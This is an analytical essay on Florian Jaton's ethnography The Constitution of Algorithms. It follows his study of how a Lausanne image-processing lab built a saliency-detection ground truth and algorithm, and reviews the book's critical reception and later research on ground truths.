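# Florian Jaton's The Constitution of Algorithms: Argument and Reception

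## The book's question and the laboratory study behind it

*The Constitution of Algorithms* (2021) is a book by Florian Jaton, a sociologist at the University of Lausanne, about how computer scientists make algorithms. For about two and a half years, Jaton belonged to a Swiss university laboratory that develops methods for processing digital images, and he wrote down what his colleagues did. He concludes that algorithms come out of three intertwined kinds of work. In ground-truthing, people define a problem and build a database of right answers to it. In programming, they write instructions that make a computer do what they want. In formulating, they translate their data into the form of known mathematical objects. The book belongs to science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another.

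The book began as a doctoral thesis. The University of Lausanne's notice of the public defence, *Soutenance de la thèse de M. Florian Jaton* (2017), gives the same title and the date of 6 November 2017. Jaton reworked what he calls a "cumbersome thesis" during a postdoctoral stay in Paris, and MIT Press published it in its Inside Technology series as a free download. Geoffrey Bowker, an STS scholar at the University of California, Irvine, who sat on the thesis jury, wrote the foreword.

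Each of the book's three parts covers one activity and includes one case study from the laboratory, in chapters 2, 4 and 6. Chapter 1 covers the site and the method. Chapters 3 and 5 are historical and theoretical, and cover why so few people have watched programmers at work and how mathematics came to look like pure thought. The order is for the reader's convenience, since the three activities constantly overlapped in the laboratory.

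### What Jaton was reacting against

By 2013 scholars had been criticising the social effects of computer systems for about fifteen years. Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum wrote in 2000 about the hidden influence of the rules search engines used to classify web pages. Oscar Gandy warned in 2002 that data mining could enable "rational discrimination", and Introna and David Wood looked in 2004 for bias in facial recognition systems that others presented as impartial. In March 2013 Barocas, Hood and Ziewitz remarked in *Governing Algorithms* that algorithms had become "somewhat of a modern myth" and asked what exactly algorithms do. Jaton told the anthropologist Ilana Gershon, in an interview about his book, that this line of criticism may have peaked with Frank Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015), an account of how powerful firms abuse secrecy for profit.

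Malte Ziewitz later named this pattern the "algorithmic drama". Jaton and Vinck (2022) describe it as a loop in *Politicizing algorithms by other means*. Critics show that algorithms have power over people, which prompts calls to regulate them. Would-be regulators then find that algorithms are inscrutable, sometimes even to their makers. This makes algorithms seem even more powerful, so the calls for regulation grow louder, but the algorithms remain inscrutable.

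Jaton's complaint was practical. "How indeed to act against abstract, floating, and obscure entities?" he asked Gershon. He thought the critics had left themselves unable to act against algorithms because of how they studied them. They worked from their offices, using reports, software and academic papers from which the makers had already removed the traces of how the algorithms were built.

This is a little hard on Pasquale, who has not given up. He treats transparency as only a first step and wants the key decisions of big firms to be fair and open to criticism. The obscurity in his book also comes largely from companies keeping secrets, and an ethnographer has no right to enter a company. Jaton's diagnosis better fits critics who treat code and mathematics as opaque by nature, because describing how ordinary people write code and choose formulas does remove some of that opacity.

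Jaton takes his argument for describing this work from the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Anselm Strauss, who pointed out that some work is better left unseen. He gives the example of a trapeze act. An audience that knew every detail of the rigging and training would enjoy the show less. After an accident, though, the disputing parties need those details, and the invisibility has become "negative". He holds that algorithms have now reached this stage, and that people quarrelling over an algorithm might at least start to negotiate if they knew what its makers need and value.

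Jaton sets aside two other questions, which one of his opening examples illustrates. In 2017 NASA gave its Curiosity rover on Mars a new driving algorithm, which adjusts the rover's speed over sharp stones and cuts the load on its leading and middle wheels by up to 20 percent. A sociologist could study what this algorithm does for the mission. Another could study how engineers maintain it, since they would have to change its parameters if the rover lost a piece of equipment. Jaton wants to know how such an algorithm comes to exist. He admits that the three questions overlap, because makers have future uses in mind and use old algorithms to make new ones.

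### The textbook definition and four objections

Computer science has a well-established account of what an algorithm is. In Jaton's first week, a colleague suggested that he take the undergraduate course on algorithms, which might let him finish his research very quickly.

According to the textbooks Jaton consulted, an algorithm is a step-by-step method, unambiguous enough for a computer to carry out, that solves a stated problem by turning any permitted input into the desired output. He takes the wording about inputs and outputs from Steven Skiena. Donald Knuth is his source for the idea that the field's task is to decide which of several algorithms for the same problem is best.

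Sorting shows how well this works. The input is any list of *n* names, and the desired output is the same names in alphabetical order. Because the problem defines the correct output, a mathematician can prove that a method always produces it and can count the steps. In the worst case, inserting names into place one at a time takes a number of steps that grows as *n*², while repeatedly merging shorter sorted lists takes a number that grows as *n* log *n*. For a million names, the first method takes roughly fifty thousand times as many steps, ignoring constants.

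Jaton has four objections, and the most important for the rest of the book is that textbook authors start from a problem that is already defined. People first had to decide what the problem was and what would count as a solution, and he calls this collective work problematization.

Jaton also objects to how the textbooks frame the competition between algorithms. Ranking algorithms requires a test, and the people who define a problem often supply the test too, sometimes before any algorithm exists. An algorithm may then win partly because its makers managed to attach their own test to the problem.

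The other two objections concern the work of making algorithms. Textbook authors treat writing code as a means to an end, but Jaton says that it sometimes changes the algorithm itself. Textbooks also present mathematical statements ready for use, without explaining where they came from. He wants to know how people choose a particular formula, and what they have to do to their data before any formula will fit.

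These objections barely affect sorting, since researchers agree on what alphabetical order is, but they matter for tasks where no one can state the desired output in advance. Jaton's colleagues worked on one such task, saliency detection, which means finding the parts of an image that attract a viewer's attention. Viewers differ, so someone has to decide what the right output is before anyone can look for a method that produces it.

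Jaton says in the book that he does not contest the results of the mathematical study of algorithms and only wants to add to them. But he told Gershon that the book "challenges the traditional conception". His evidence supports only the more modest claim, because nothing he saw in the laboratory bears on whether a proof about sorting is correct.

### How to watch an algorithm being made

Jaton takes his general picture of the world from actor-network theory, an approach that Madeleine Akrich, Michel Callon and Bruno Latour developed in Paris. Its basic term is the actant, which means anything, human or not, that makes a difference to a situation. On Mars the actants include NASA, the rover's cameras, the sharp stones and the algorithm. A spreadsheet can therefore get as much attention in Jaton's account as a person does. The sociologist's job is to trace the connections between actants, called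 associations, and to describe the small difference that each one makes. The sociologist may not explain events by "social forces" or "economic rationality". Jaton reserves the word "sociology" for the tracing and calls the other approach "social science", though he concedes in a note that only a minority of scholars share this view of the social.

The most important kind of actant is the inscription, a written or drawn trace (a table, a graph, a line of code, an article) that lasts, travels and stands for something else. Jaton illustrates these three properties with familiar examples. The planet Mars lasts but cannot be moved, and a jar of Nutella lasts and travels but does not stand for anything else. A newspaper report lasts, travels and represents people who are somewhere else. Laboratory work consists largely of turning inscriptions into other inscriptions, which helps an ethnographer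 because inscriptions can be collected and compared.

The model for this kind of research is *Laboratory Life* (1979), in which Latour and Steve Woolgar described a biological laboratory as explorers might describe a tribe they had lived with. They followed how scientists there assembled and compared traces to arrive at a fact about a substance in the brain. In what STS scholars call a laboratory study, a researcher joins a laboratory, learns enough to talk sensibly with its members, takes notes for a long time, and then leaves to write. Researchers had already studied biologists and physicists this way, but very few had studied computer scientists.

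Jaton studied a laboratory because, although he finds computer scientists' many papers and textbooks useful, he doesn't treat them as records of what anybody actually did. He relies on Michael Lynch and Lucy Suchman, whose work draws on ethnomethodology, the study of the methods people use to make their everyday activities orderly and intelligible to one another. Lynch observed that the instructions in a scientific paper's methods section are written for readers who already know how to do the work, so they omit the unwritten know-how. Suchman made a similar point about manuals, which describe how work ought to go and leave out the contingencies. Jaton adds that researchers write papers to win readers over from rival algorithms, so they have little reason to mention their hesitations.

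Jaton took his unit of description, the course of action, from Jacques Theureau, a French ergonomics researcher who had studied traffic management, the control of nuclear reactors and musical composition. A course of action is a sequence of gestures, looks, talk and interactions that an observer can describe and that may end by producing something. For example, a programmer types a line, reads an error message, asks a neighbour, types again and ends up with a working script. Jaton calls several courses of action with a shared aim an activity, and he treats ground-truthing, programming and formulating as activities. The method is slow, and Jaton estimates that describing a small, ordinary sequence can take a dozen pages, which limits how many cases a book can hold.

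Jaton reports that once he had slowed events down enough, he could "almost do without" any inner, abstract mechanisms of thought. But his unit of analysis includes only what an observer can describe, so it could not capture silent reasoning. He can fairly claim that far more of the work is observable than talk of abstract code and obscure mathematics would suggest, but we cannot tell from his notes how much went on in his colleagues' heads.

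### Why "constitution"

Jaton avoids the word "construction", which sociologists usually use when they study how something came to be. His reason comes from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, who wrote about birth certificates in 1974. A certificate records a name, a date and the parents. The recording office discards everything the parents might want to remember about the day. Other offices then rely on the certificate, and the official version of the birth prevails over the parents' version.

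Jaton turns this into what he calls "Dorothy Smith's law", the principle that a text describing a reality also helps to establish it, at the expense of other realities. He applies the law to sociologists, himself included. In his view, authors who write about "construction" show how other people made something without saying what they themselves are making. Colleagues had already proposed "enactment", "instauration" and "edification" as replacements. He prefers "constitution" because the word means both a process of coming into being and a founding document, and because people can amend a constitution. Other researchers may add activities to his three.

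Jaton openly calls his account partial and partisan, which leaves the reader wondering how to tell a good partisan account from a bad one. He insists that some texts are more faithful than others, and he names three tests. An account must bring out what is crucial to the practitioners' work, reveal surprising connections that the evidence supports, and give people new ways to engage with the matter in dispute. He says that an account that fails any one of these tests fails as a whole. An outsider can try to apply the second and third tests, but only computer scientists are well placed to apply the first.

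### Two and a half years in the Lab

Jaton had no training in computer science, and the professors he first approached found his questions too abstract. He gained access because the technical institute was setting up a centre for digital humanities and wanted closer links with the neighbouring university where he worked. The director of an image-processing laboratory supported his application for a national fellowship, which he won in September 2013.

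In the book, Jaton calls the place "the Lab" and disguises the institute, but his acknowledgments thank the laboratory's director by name, Sabine Süsstrunk of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. The University of Lausanne lists Süsstrunk as co-supervisor of the thesis, so the head of the laboratory under study also helped to supervise the study. Nothing suggests that this biased the findings, and Jaton told Gershon that he kept his critical views. He also said that some of the computer scientists saw the project as a chance to present themselves more realistically. An ethnographer with hosts like these can expect generous access but also has some reason to portray them kindly.

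The Lab had ten to sixteen members at any time, including Jaton, and most were doctoral students in their twenties. They shared seven offices along one corridor and had their own cafeteria. Their main job was to publish new image-processing algorithms in journals and at conferences.

Jaton arrived at the Lab in November 2013. He gives the end of his fieldwork as February, March and April 2016 in different places, and as December 2015 in *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017), the article that grew into chapter 2. About two and a half years is a safe estimate, and it agrees with the 30 months he mentions in a later essay, *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*. The publisher's abstract for the book refers to a "four-year ethnographic study", but four years was the length of the doctoral project, which also included a year in California after he left the Lab.

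Jaton divided his fieldwork into seven types of situation. Nearly all the material for the case studies comes from two of them: the meetings of a small project team that he joined from November 2013 to June 2014, and work at the desks, including sessions in which colleagues helped him write code for a small project of his own. The other five were the weekly laboratory meetings, talks by visitors, classes and tutorials, 25 semi-structured interviews, and everyday conversation over coffee, at lunch or in the pub. He considers the conversations much more valuable than the interviews. The weekly meetings were of limited use because people presented results there but said little about how they had reached them.

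In the evenings he typed up his notes as separate text files. He named each file with the type of situation, the date, the colleague's initials, the topic and the original notebook pages, and he wrote short programs to search the collection. He left with about 1,000 pages of handwritten notes, 2,000 text files and hundreds of recordings.

A study of one laboratory can show that a kind of work exists and follow it step by step, but it cannot show how common that work is. Jaton also did not see what happens when an algorithm leaves the laboratory and becomes part of a product. He took part in the Lab's work throughout. Its rules obliged him to present his own results like everyone else, and the director had assigned him to the project that became his first case study. Taking part taught him enough to follow technical talk that a visitor would not have understood. It also means that he helped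 to produce some of the scenes he describes, especially the coding sessions, which took place because he needed help. He alone selected the material, and he says that only an "infinitesimal quantity" of it could go into the book. The earliest scene he chose dates from 7 November 2013, a few days after his arrival, when he walked into the Lab's cafeteria to meet three colleagues who were planning a paper.

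## Ground-truthing: what the recorded project meetings show

The three colleagues were CL, a postdoctoral researcher, and two doctoral students, GY and BJ. Jaton calls them the Group and gives only their initials. They wanted to make a new algorithm for saliency detection. The papers Jaton had read on the subject beforehand had confused him. He could not see how a program would detect something viewers disagree about, and the papers repeatedly used the term "ground truth", which made him, as an STS scholar, highly suspicious.

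A ground truth is a database that pairs input data with the outputs people have decided an algorithm should produce. For saliency detection, it pairs photographs with copies on which someone has marked the parts that stand out. The Group needed such a database to design and test its algorithm, and building one took up most of the project.

### Five steps and two scores

According to Jaton's book, researchers in image processing build a detection algorithm in five steps, whether they want it to find faces, cars or salient regions:

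1. They collect a finite set of images.
2. People mark by hand what the algorithm should find in each image. These marks are the targets.
3. The researchers store the plain images together with their marked counterparts. This database is the ground truth.
4. They design the algorithm on one part of the database, the training set, by looking for numerical properties that distinguish the targets from everything else.
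5. They run the algorithm on the rest, the evaluation set, and count its hits and misses.

Jaton explains the scoring with an invented example. An algorithm finds 30 targets (true positives), misses 18 (false negatives), and picks out 12 things that are not targets (false positives). Precision is the share of the algorithm's detections that are correct, here 30/42, or 0.71. Recall is the share of the targets that the algorithm finds, here 30/48, or 0.625. The book gives recall as 0.62, and its verbal definition of recall describes precision, but the calculation is sound.

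Neither score means much alone. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2007) pointed out in *Learning to Detect A Salient Object* that an algorithm that selects the whole image gets perfect recall. Researchers therefore combine precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) into an F-measure. Liu and colleagues used *F* = 1.5*PR* / (0.5*P* + *R*), which favours precision and would give Jaton's example 0.68.

All these scores measure agreement with the people who did the marking. If an algorithm picks out a dog that nobody marked, that counts as a false positive, even if the dog is striking.

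### How saliency became a computable problem

Saliency was a harder target than faces or cars, because people seldom disagree about whether a picture contains a face or a car. In *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (1998), Itti, Koch and Niebur described a program that imitated early vision in primates. It compared each spot in an image with its surroundings for brightness, colour and the orientation of edges, combined 42 such maps into one "saliency map", and visited the peaks from highest to lowest. They could check the program on artificial images, such as a field of bars in which one has a different tilt. But they wrote that for many real photographs "no objective reference is available for comparison" and observers might disagree.

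Jaton quotes that remark but not the sentence after it, where Itti and colleagues say that the program mostly visited objects of interest, such as faces, flags and vehicles. So they already had a rough idea of what a good answer was, but no way to score one.

Liu and colleagues narrowed the question to which single object in a picture attracts the most attention, and they treated every pixel as part of either that object or the background. They collected 130,099 images, mostly from image forums and search engines, and selected 20,840 that suited this definition. Over about three weeks, three people each drew a rectangle around the most salient object in every image. The three rectangles overlapped by more than 80 percent in about 13,000 images. Liu and colleagues picked 5,000 of these at random and had nine other people relabel them. Each pixel's final value was the share of these labellers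 who had included it, so a pixel inside six of the nine rectangles got 0.67.

The labellers had disagreed mainly over pictures with several separate objects, or with one object whose parts were interesting in themselves. Liu and colleagues left such pictures out of the set of 5,000, so they made saliency computable partly by choosing photographs in which the salient object was obvious.

On those 5,000 images, the overall error of Liu and colleagues' algorithm was 49 and 38 percent lower than that of two older algorithms. One of these, by Itti and colleagues, does not produce rectangles, so Liu and colleagues had to convert its output first. The test measured how well each algorithm drew a box around one object, which was the task the new algorithm was designed for. No other large test was available at the time, and Liu and colleagues put theirs online for anyone to download.

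An algorithm that traces a bird exactly covers less of the rectangle around the bird than a crude blob does, so scoring against rectangles can rank the more accurate algorithm lower. In *A two stage approach to saliency detection in images*, Wang and Li (2008) therefore labelled the exact contours in 300 of the images by hand. After that, researchers competed mainly on accuracy and speed. A 2013 table that Jaton reproduces lists twelve methods, which took between 0.002 and 40 seconds per image.

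Jaton says the 2007 definition of the problem "remained unchallenged" until the Group challenged it. This is a little strong, since he himself mentions later datasets with two objects, and Liu and colleagues had already listed multiple objects and non-rectangular shapes as their next steps.

### What the Group wanted

At the meeting on 7 November 2013, CL and GY explained the plan to Jaton. Existing algorithms found one or two objects in simple pictures and ignored faces, although faces attract attention immediately. The Group wanted an algorithm that would find several objects and faces in cluttered photographs, trace their outlines and rank them by importance. GY mentioned image display and compression as possible uses. The plan also suited the students' existing work, since GY had a program that separated objects by contrast and BJ had one that detected faces.

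The existing ground truths contained few faces and at most one or two objects per image, so the Group could not have used them to extract the properties of the new targets or to check whether an algorithm found them. Ranking also required more labels per image. Labels from a few people show only whether something was marked, while labels from dozens make it possible to compare the share who marked a face with the share who marked a car. Liu and colleagues could not easily have organised that many labels in 2007, but by 2013 the Group could buy them through crowdsourcing, which means paying many strangers online to do small tasks.

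### Eight hundred photographs and thirty workers

CL had asked for at least 1,000 images. By December the Group had 800, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and 632 of them contained faces. Its members argued about what to include. On 21 November BJ objected to a basketball photograph because he recognised some of the players. CL agreed that fame makes a face more important and did not want the algorithm to model that, so the Group left out famous people and buildings. The Group also wanted faces seen from the front and from the side. GY found balancing the numbers of each a "real pain", and CL settled for having some of both.

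On 12 December they discussed what to ask the workers. CL wondered whether people could trace the objects themselves. GY expected "a very sloppy job", or one that was too slow and expensive, and proposed rectangles instead. He argued that people disagree about which things are salient but hardly ever about where a thing ends. "You know where the tree ends," he said. The workers would therefore vote on which things were salient, and the Lab would draw the outlines.

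The Group wrote a web application of about 700 lines of code for the task and hired 30 workers through the company ShortTask for about US$950, which is less than $32 per worker before any fee the company took. On sites like ShortTask's, whoever commissions a task decides whether the result is valid. A worker whose result they refuse isn't paid and usually can't appeal.

By February 2014 the Group had tens of thousands of rectangles. It overlaid the rectangles for each image to make a "weight map", in which the most frequently marked areas had the highest values. It then used a standard formula to set a threshold and removed everything below it. BJ and Jaton spent two weeks tracing the objects in the remaining regions by hand, and each object received the average weight of its region. If only a few workers had marked an object, the threshold could remove it, and the algorithm would then lose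 points for finding it.

The ground truth was ready in March. The Group took 200 images as its training set, spent almost a month turning their properties into code, and ran the resulting algorithm on the rest. It clearly beat eight published algorithms. Jaton's 2017 article gives slightly different figures (1,000 lines of code, one week of tracing and 250 training images), but the differences don't affect the argument.

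The transcripts also differ between the article and the book, and that matters a little more. Jaton says he "slightly reworked" them to make them easier to read. In the article, CL accepts rectangles if they are easy "for the workers", but in the book CL says "for the users". Jaton argues in the book that the Group's habit of saying "users" shows how little it knew about the conditions of this labour. In the book's version of the first meeting, CL also says that no ground truth for faces exists. The article lacks that sentence, though GY makes much the same point in both. The transcripts are good evidence of what the Group decided and why, but not of its exact words.

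### The rejected paper

The Group submitted its paper to an important European conference and learned on 19 June 2014 that the three reviewers had rejected it. They found the technical work sound but doubted that adding faces was useful. All three also complained that the Group had tested its algorithm only on its own ground truth. One asked for separate results on images with and without faces.

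BJ told Jaton that such tests made no sense because most of the other datasets had no more than ten images with faces and typically showed a car or a bird in the centre. He also thought conferences reward "classical improvement" and misunderstand new ideas. Jaton gives a less flattering reason: the Group's algorithm "would certainly" have lost to algorithms designed for the older datasets. This is plausible, but he reports no such test, although he says the Group could easily have run one with its existing code. The claim he draws from this episode therefore rests partly on a prediction.

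BJ's defence also works against the Group. If it is unfair to test a model for cluttered scenes on pictures of single birds, the Group was equally unfair when it tested eight rival models for single birds on cluttered scenes. Jaton partly concedes this when he says the Group's mistake may have been to present a better definition of the problem as a better score.

A year later the Group submitted a paper on the same ground truth and algorithm to a smaller conference. This time it presented the ground truth as the main contribution and the algorithm as an example of what one could do with it. The paper won the prize for best short paper.

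### "We get the algorithms of our ground truths"

Jaton concludes that "to a certain extent, we get the algorithms of our ground truths". He proposes two ways of looking at an algorithm, which he considers complementary. In the axiomatic view, the one found in textbooks, the problem is taken as given and the question is how well the mathematics and the code solve it. In the problem-oriented view, an algorithm is a set of instructions for retrieving outputs that particular people defined beforehand, and the question is who those people were and how they chose the outputs.

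*Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff 2026), which adopts Jaton's definition of ground truths, describes a case that shows why one needs both views. Researchers trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain, and it was right 74 percent of the time. They then relabelled the same pixels with 5 broader types, and a new model reached 92 percent. This looks like progress on the axiomatic view, but someone choosing a landing site may need the 14 types.

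Jaton also calls the ground truth the "contingent yet necessary bias" of the Group's algorithm. He thinks people can and should replace harmful biases, but only with other biases. He suggests that psychologists, linguists, artists and activists could help build ground truths. We can't judge from the Group's project whether that would work, because the only outsiders involved were 30 workers who drew rectangles as instructed.

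The meetings support the central claim well in one respect. We can follow particular decisions, such as leaving out famous faces, into the data that the Group used to design and score its algorithm. But the planned algorithm also influenced the choice of data. The Group chose photographs to suit the algorithm it had in mind, partly because GY and BJ had already written two halves of that algorithm. Jaton allows for this influence in a brief aside.

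With the words "to a certain extent", Jaton concedes that a ground truth is not enough to produce an algorithm. The Group still had to choose mathematical operations and write code. The older datasets also show this, since researchers built many different algorithms on the same definition of saliency, some of them thousands of times faster than others.

Jaton goes further when he says that algorithms from ground truths with different targets are "irreducibly different and not commensurable". Research on a related task, predicting where people will look in an image, gives some reason to doubt this. In *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias*, Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge (2025) trained models on one of five datasets and tested them on the others. The models' scores fell by more than 40 percent, and training on four datasets at once still left 58 percent of that gap. This strongly supports the view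 that a dataset shapes the models trained on it. But Kümmerer and colleagues then closed 76 percent of the remaining gap by adjusting fewer than 20 settings for each new dataset, such as how strongly viewers prefer the centre of an image, so most of each model carried over. However, their datasets all record the same kind of behaviour, whereas the Group and Liu and colleagues had asked their labellers different questions, so the gap between those two ground truths may be harder to close.

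Jaton calls it a "reasonable hypothesis" that ground truths lie behind many algorithms. For fields other than image processing, he relies on other scholars' studies of climate models, spam filters and financial trading. The claim does not cover tasks such as sorting, which need no ground truth.

Ground truths were also unusually easy to notice in Jaton's case, because the Group had set out to redefine its problem. Researchers who downloaded an existing dataset adopted its definition of saliency too, but an ethnographer at their meetings might never have heard anyone discuss it.

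## How reviewers judged the book and how later research has used it

In 2021 and 2022, a French social science review site, a philosophy site, the Swedish journal *Sociologisk Forskning*, a daily newspaper and a technology news site published pieces on the book. Several reviewers admired how much ordinary work Jaton had made visible, but they disagreed about how much that work reveals of the algorithms people worry about.

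Three reviewers also simplified Jaton's argument by presenting ground-truthing, programming and formulating as successive stages, though he treats them as intertwined. Ben Dickson goes furthest in The Next Web's *Here's how algorithms are made* (2022), a reprint from the site TechTalks. He describes formulating as a last phase, in which a finished and tested algorithm becomes a mathematical object that others can build on. In the book, formulating is part of making the algorithm. The mistake is fairly easy to make because the book gives each activity its own part.

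### Introduction or case studies

Clay Spinuzzi (2022), in *Reading :: The Constitution of Algorithms*, found the ethnography disappointing. He learned a lot about how people develop algorithms, but the insights "felt small and incremental". He thought Jaton had mainly extended to computing what Latour and Woolgar had already shown in *Laboratory Life*. He advised readers to spend most of their time in chapter 1, apparently meaning the introduction, since all his page references for it fall there. He also agreed with Jaton's admission that the case studies might seem "quite tenuous" compared with the influence of algorithms on the world.

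Later researchers have not followed this advice, since the idea they have taken from Jaton, his account of ground truths, comes from a case study. Spinuzzi's argument is stronger for the rest of the fieldwork, because none of the later work by others discussed below uses what Jaton wrote about programming or formulating.

Dickson, who writes code himself, was more impressed by Jaton's account of the sessions in which colleagues helped him write code. It made Dickson reflect on small details of his own work that he takes for granted. One of Jaton's tests for a good account is that it brings out what is crucial to the practitioners, and Dickson's reaction is some evidence, though weak, that this one does. Jaton told him that the most overlooked part of programming is the small notes and experiments that programmers write along the way and then delete.

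Emma Stamm reviewed the book in "Salience Machines" (2021), published in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective. She opened by crediting Jaton with asking where algorithms come from, a question that other researchers imply but rarely ask directly. She also linked algorithms to books and called the mood of Jaton's book "passionate and reverent". Jaton replied in *Matters of Social Epistemology* (2022) that he agreed with almost everything in the review and would explore only those two remarks.

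On the first, he argued that books and algorithms are both collections of inscriptions that help shape the world. A book needs a reader, whereas an algorithm takes in inscriptions, processes them and puts out new ones, which other algorithms can take in. He concluded that algorithms have more power to shape the world than books, but that the difference is one of intensity, not kind.

On the second point, he asked whether critique can do without passion. He wrote that Marx was fascinated by capitalism, and that Latour and Woolgar could hardly have spent two years in a laboratory that bored them. This is a fair defence of enthusiasm, but Jaton, unlike Marx, needed the people he studied to give him access.

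### How far one laboratory can stand for Google

The most searching review is Olivier Alexandre's, in *L'assemblée des algorithmes* (August 2021). He thinks Jaton has kept the scientific half of his promise. He finds the reconstruction precise, and the book also a clear introduction to Latour's sometimes difficult tradition. But he calls the Lausanne laboratory a "peripheral" case, and says following its members does not quite show how Amazon, Facebook, Google or Netflix steer people's behaviour worldwide.

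Alexandre then draws a finding from his own objection, one he thinks Jaton shows almost unintentionally. Most algorithms, he argues, resemble that of the Group, whose first paper a conference rejected. They go through harsh selection, attract few users and are soon forgotten, so they have practically no power over anybody. Public debate seldom covers this.

Jaton anticipates the objection about size in the book's first chapter, where he imagines a reader asking how he dares to treat a sixteen-person laboratory on the same level as Google or the National Security Agency. He answers that industry draws on academic work, and he gives examples from talks he attended. In November 2015, a former Lab member who had moved to Instagram presented a new browsing system whose main components came from a 2014 conference paper. In June 2014, another former member described a project at the electronics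 company NEC that a team of five had derived from papers at a 2013 conference. The visitors worked in teams about as large as the Lab's and read the same literature, though their salaries were quite different. Companies also publish research themselves, and a paper by four Microsoft researchers won the best paper award at a leading computer vision conference in 2016.

This answers part of the objection. If methods from academic papers end up in Instagram, a laboratory that writes such papers is less peripheral than its size suggests. But the talks don't show how people inside a large firm choose their data, or who can overrule them. A visitor's talk, like the Lab's weekly meetings, presumably covered results more than how people had reached them. The two speakers Jaton describes in detail had also trained in the Lab, so their resemblance to its members is unsurprising. He also concedes that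 academic methods rarely work as products until other people have changed them considerably.

### Who would criticise algorithms, and how

Alexandre's second complaint, a political one, is that Jaton wants public dispute over algorithms but says nothing about how democratic criticism of them would work. Latour once proposed a senate for environmental questions, and the philosopher Michel Serres proposed a parliament of scientists who would speak for living things. Anyone proposing an assembly for algorithms would have to say how people get a seat, who sets the agenda, and how to prevent corruption or rule by technicians. Alexandre says Jaton owes his readers at least a second volume.

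The book does end with a political argument. Jaton borrows the term "constituent power" from the philosopher Antonio Negri, who uses it to mean the power to make a constitution, as opposed to the powers an existing constitution grants. The term suits the book, whose title implies that people can amend algorithms. However, it does not meet Alexandre's request for procedures, because people exercise constituent power before any procedures exist.

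Jaton suggests that people disputing an algorithm could ask how its makers produced the ground truth, which formulas turn the inputs into the outputs, how much programming this took, and which older algorithms the makers relied on. These are good questions, but a company can decline to answer them.

The lack of procedures was partly deliberate. Jaton says in a note that he prefers Latour's word "composition" to "governance" because he thinks people who speak of governance still hope for control. By composition he means constant, laborious readjustment among people and things that keep surprising one another.

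Jaton and Vinck later gave a fuller reason for not starting with procedures. Building on Latour, they distinguish five ways in which an issue can be political, and say that it may pass through them in any order:

- Habits and standards that nobody notices any more shape how people think and what they make.
- Someone introduces a new thing that disrupts collective life.
- A public forms around the trouble that the new thing causes.
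- Allies and adversaries confront each other over who decides.
- Officials manage the problem through accepted procedures.

Jaton and Vinck argue that algorithms have acquired a public and that lawmakers have moved on to procedures, such as the Algorithmic Accountability Act introduced in the US Congress in 2019, but that the confrontation is missing. They blame the textbook definition, because people who know an algorithm only as a method for solving a problem have little to take sides about. As a remedy, they propose more historical and ethnographic research. For them, Alexandre's question is therefore premature. Their position is coherent, but it postpones the practical question until ethnographers have done more work, and lawmakers are unlikely to wait.

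Nicolas Celnik quoted two people in Libération (2021) who raised other doubts. One of them, the engineer Florimond Manca, said that nobody can negotiate with a machine. If a program replaces the clerk at a counter, a person who fits none of its categories has no one to reach a compromise with. Jaton hopes that people will negotiate with each other over how to build the program, so Manca's point doesn't refute him. But it does mean that they have to negotiate early, and that people who were not there will have to live with the result.

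Jérémie Poiroux, a doctoral student, suggested that researchers should now question the people who commission such programs. Jaton's fieldwork could not have covered this, since the Group largely set its own aims.

### Effects, uses and published techniques

Much of the critical research on algorithms starts from their effects. In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), Safiya Noble examined what Google showed people who searched for phrases such as "black girls". For years, the results included pornography. Noble documented a harm that reached anyone with a web browser, but an outsider could not follow the decisions inside the company that had led to it.

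Other researchers study algorithms in the organisations that use them. Gilles Bastin (2021), in *Le public et ses algorithmes*, pairs Jaton, who observes from inside computing, with Angèle Christin, who observes from outside. Christin studied two online newsrooms, in New York and Paris, that had the same kind of software for counting readers. In New York, the editors relied on the figures and the journalists mostly ignored them. In Paris, the editors were reluctant to use them, while the journalists looked to them for a sense of their own worth. Because the software was so similar, a study of its makers could not have predicted this difference. Bastin also notes that Christin hardly discusses the algorithms' design in her book.

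Bastin also doubts that one newsroom can represent French journalism, and suspects that a different Paris site would have given very different results. Alexandre has the same worry about the laboratory Jaton studied. Researchers who observe people closely for a long time can observe only a few, whether those people make algorithms or use them.

Bernhard Rieder's *Engines of Order* (2020) covers the history of published techniques for ordering information, such as ranking web pages by the links between them. Jaton distrusts publications as records of what people did, but a historian can use them to follow a technique that may spread through thousands of systems whose makers never meet, which an ethnographer cannot do.

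Jaton has since softened the division of labour between these approaches. He told Dickson that separating the study of effects from the study of design is "counterproductive", because designers also live with algorithms and use existing ones to build new ones. For example, he told Libération that the Group took its photographs from Flickr more or less by default, since its members used the site in their daily lives. Simplifying, he said that Flickr's users are well-off white men who post holiday pictures, so the algorithm would work better on images from that world. The mechanism is plausible, though he gave no test results to support it.

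### Ground truths after the book

In *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism* (2021), Jaton turned his account of ground truths into a way of judging them. He proposed asking how far the makers of a ground truth hesitated over choices that would lead to different futures, and how far they documented that hesitation. He looked for such choices in how they defined the problem, collected the data and labelled it. By this measure, the Group's argument about famous basketball players counts in its favour, though outsiders know of the argument only because an ethnographer was present.

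*Groundwork for AI* (Jaton 2023) covers his next major case, which was much larger. It follows the Tumor Neoantigen Selection Alliance, a consortium that worked from 2016 to 2020 on a benchmark for personalised cancer treatment. Neoantigens are fragments of mutated proteins on the surface of tumour cells. Some provoke the patient's immune system to attack the tumour, and doctors would like to know which. Finding them physically among the hundreds of thousands of other fragments on a cell is nearly impossible, so researchers use algorithms to predict them from the patient's healthy and cancerous genetic sequences. To test the predictions, they need a database of neoantigens known to provoke a response.

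The consortium produced a benchmark, but the biology and the methods for measuring an immune response had changed somewhat during the four years of work, so the results were open to dispute. Researchers used the benchmark anyway. It had taken enormous effort, and nothing else met the same need.

This case partly answers Alexandre, since the benchmark served industry as well as universities. It also complicates the book's argument. When the Group decided what counts as salient, the only fact it could get wrong was what viewers notice. But whether immune cells respond to a neoantigen is a fact about a patient's body, so this kind of ground truth can be wrong as well as partial. The evidence also differs from the book's, since Jaton relied here on published literature and 12 interviews with participants.

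Jaton and other researchers have used each other's terms. He described the cancer study as an example of "ground-truth tracing", a term coined by Edward Kang.

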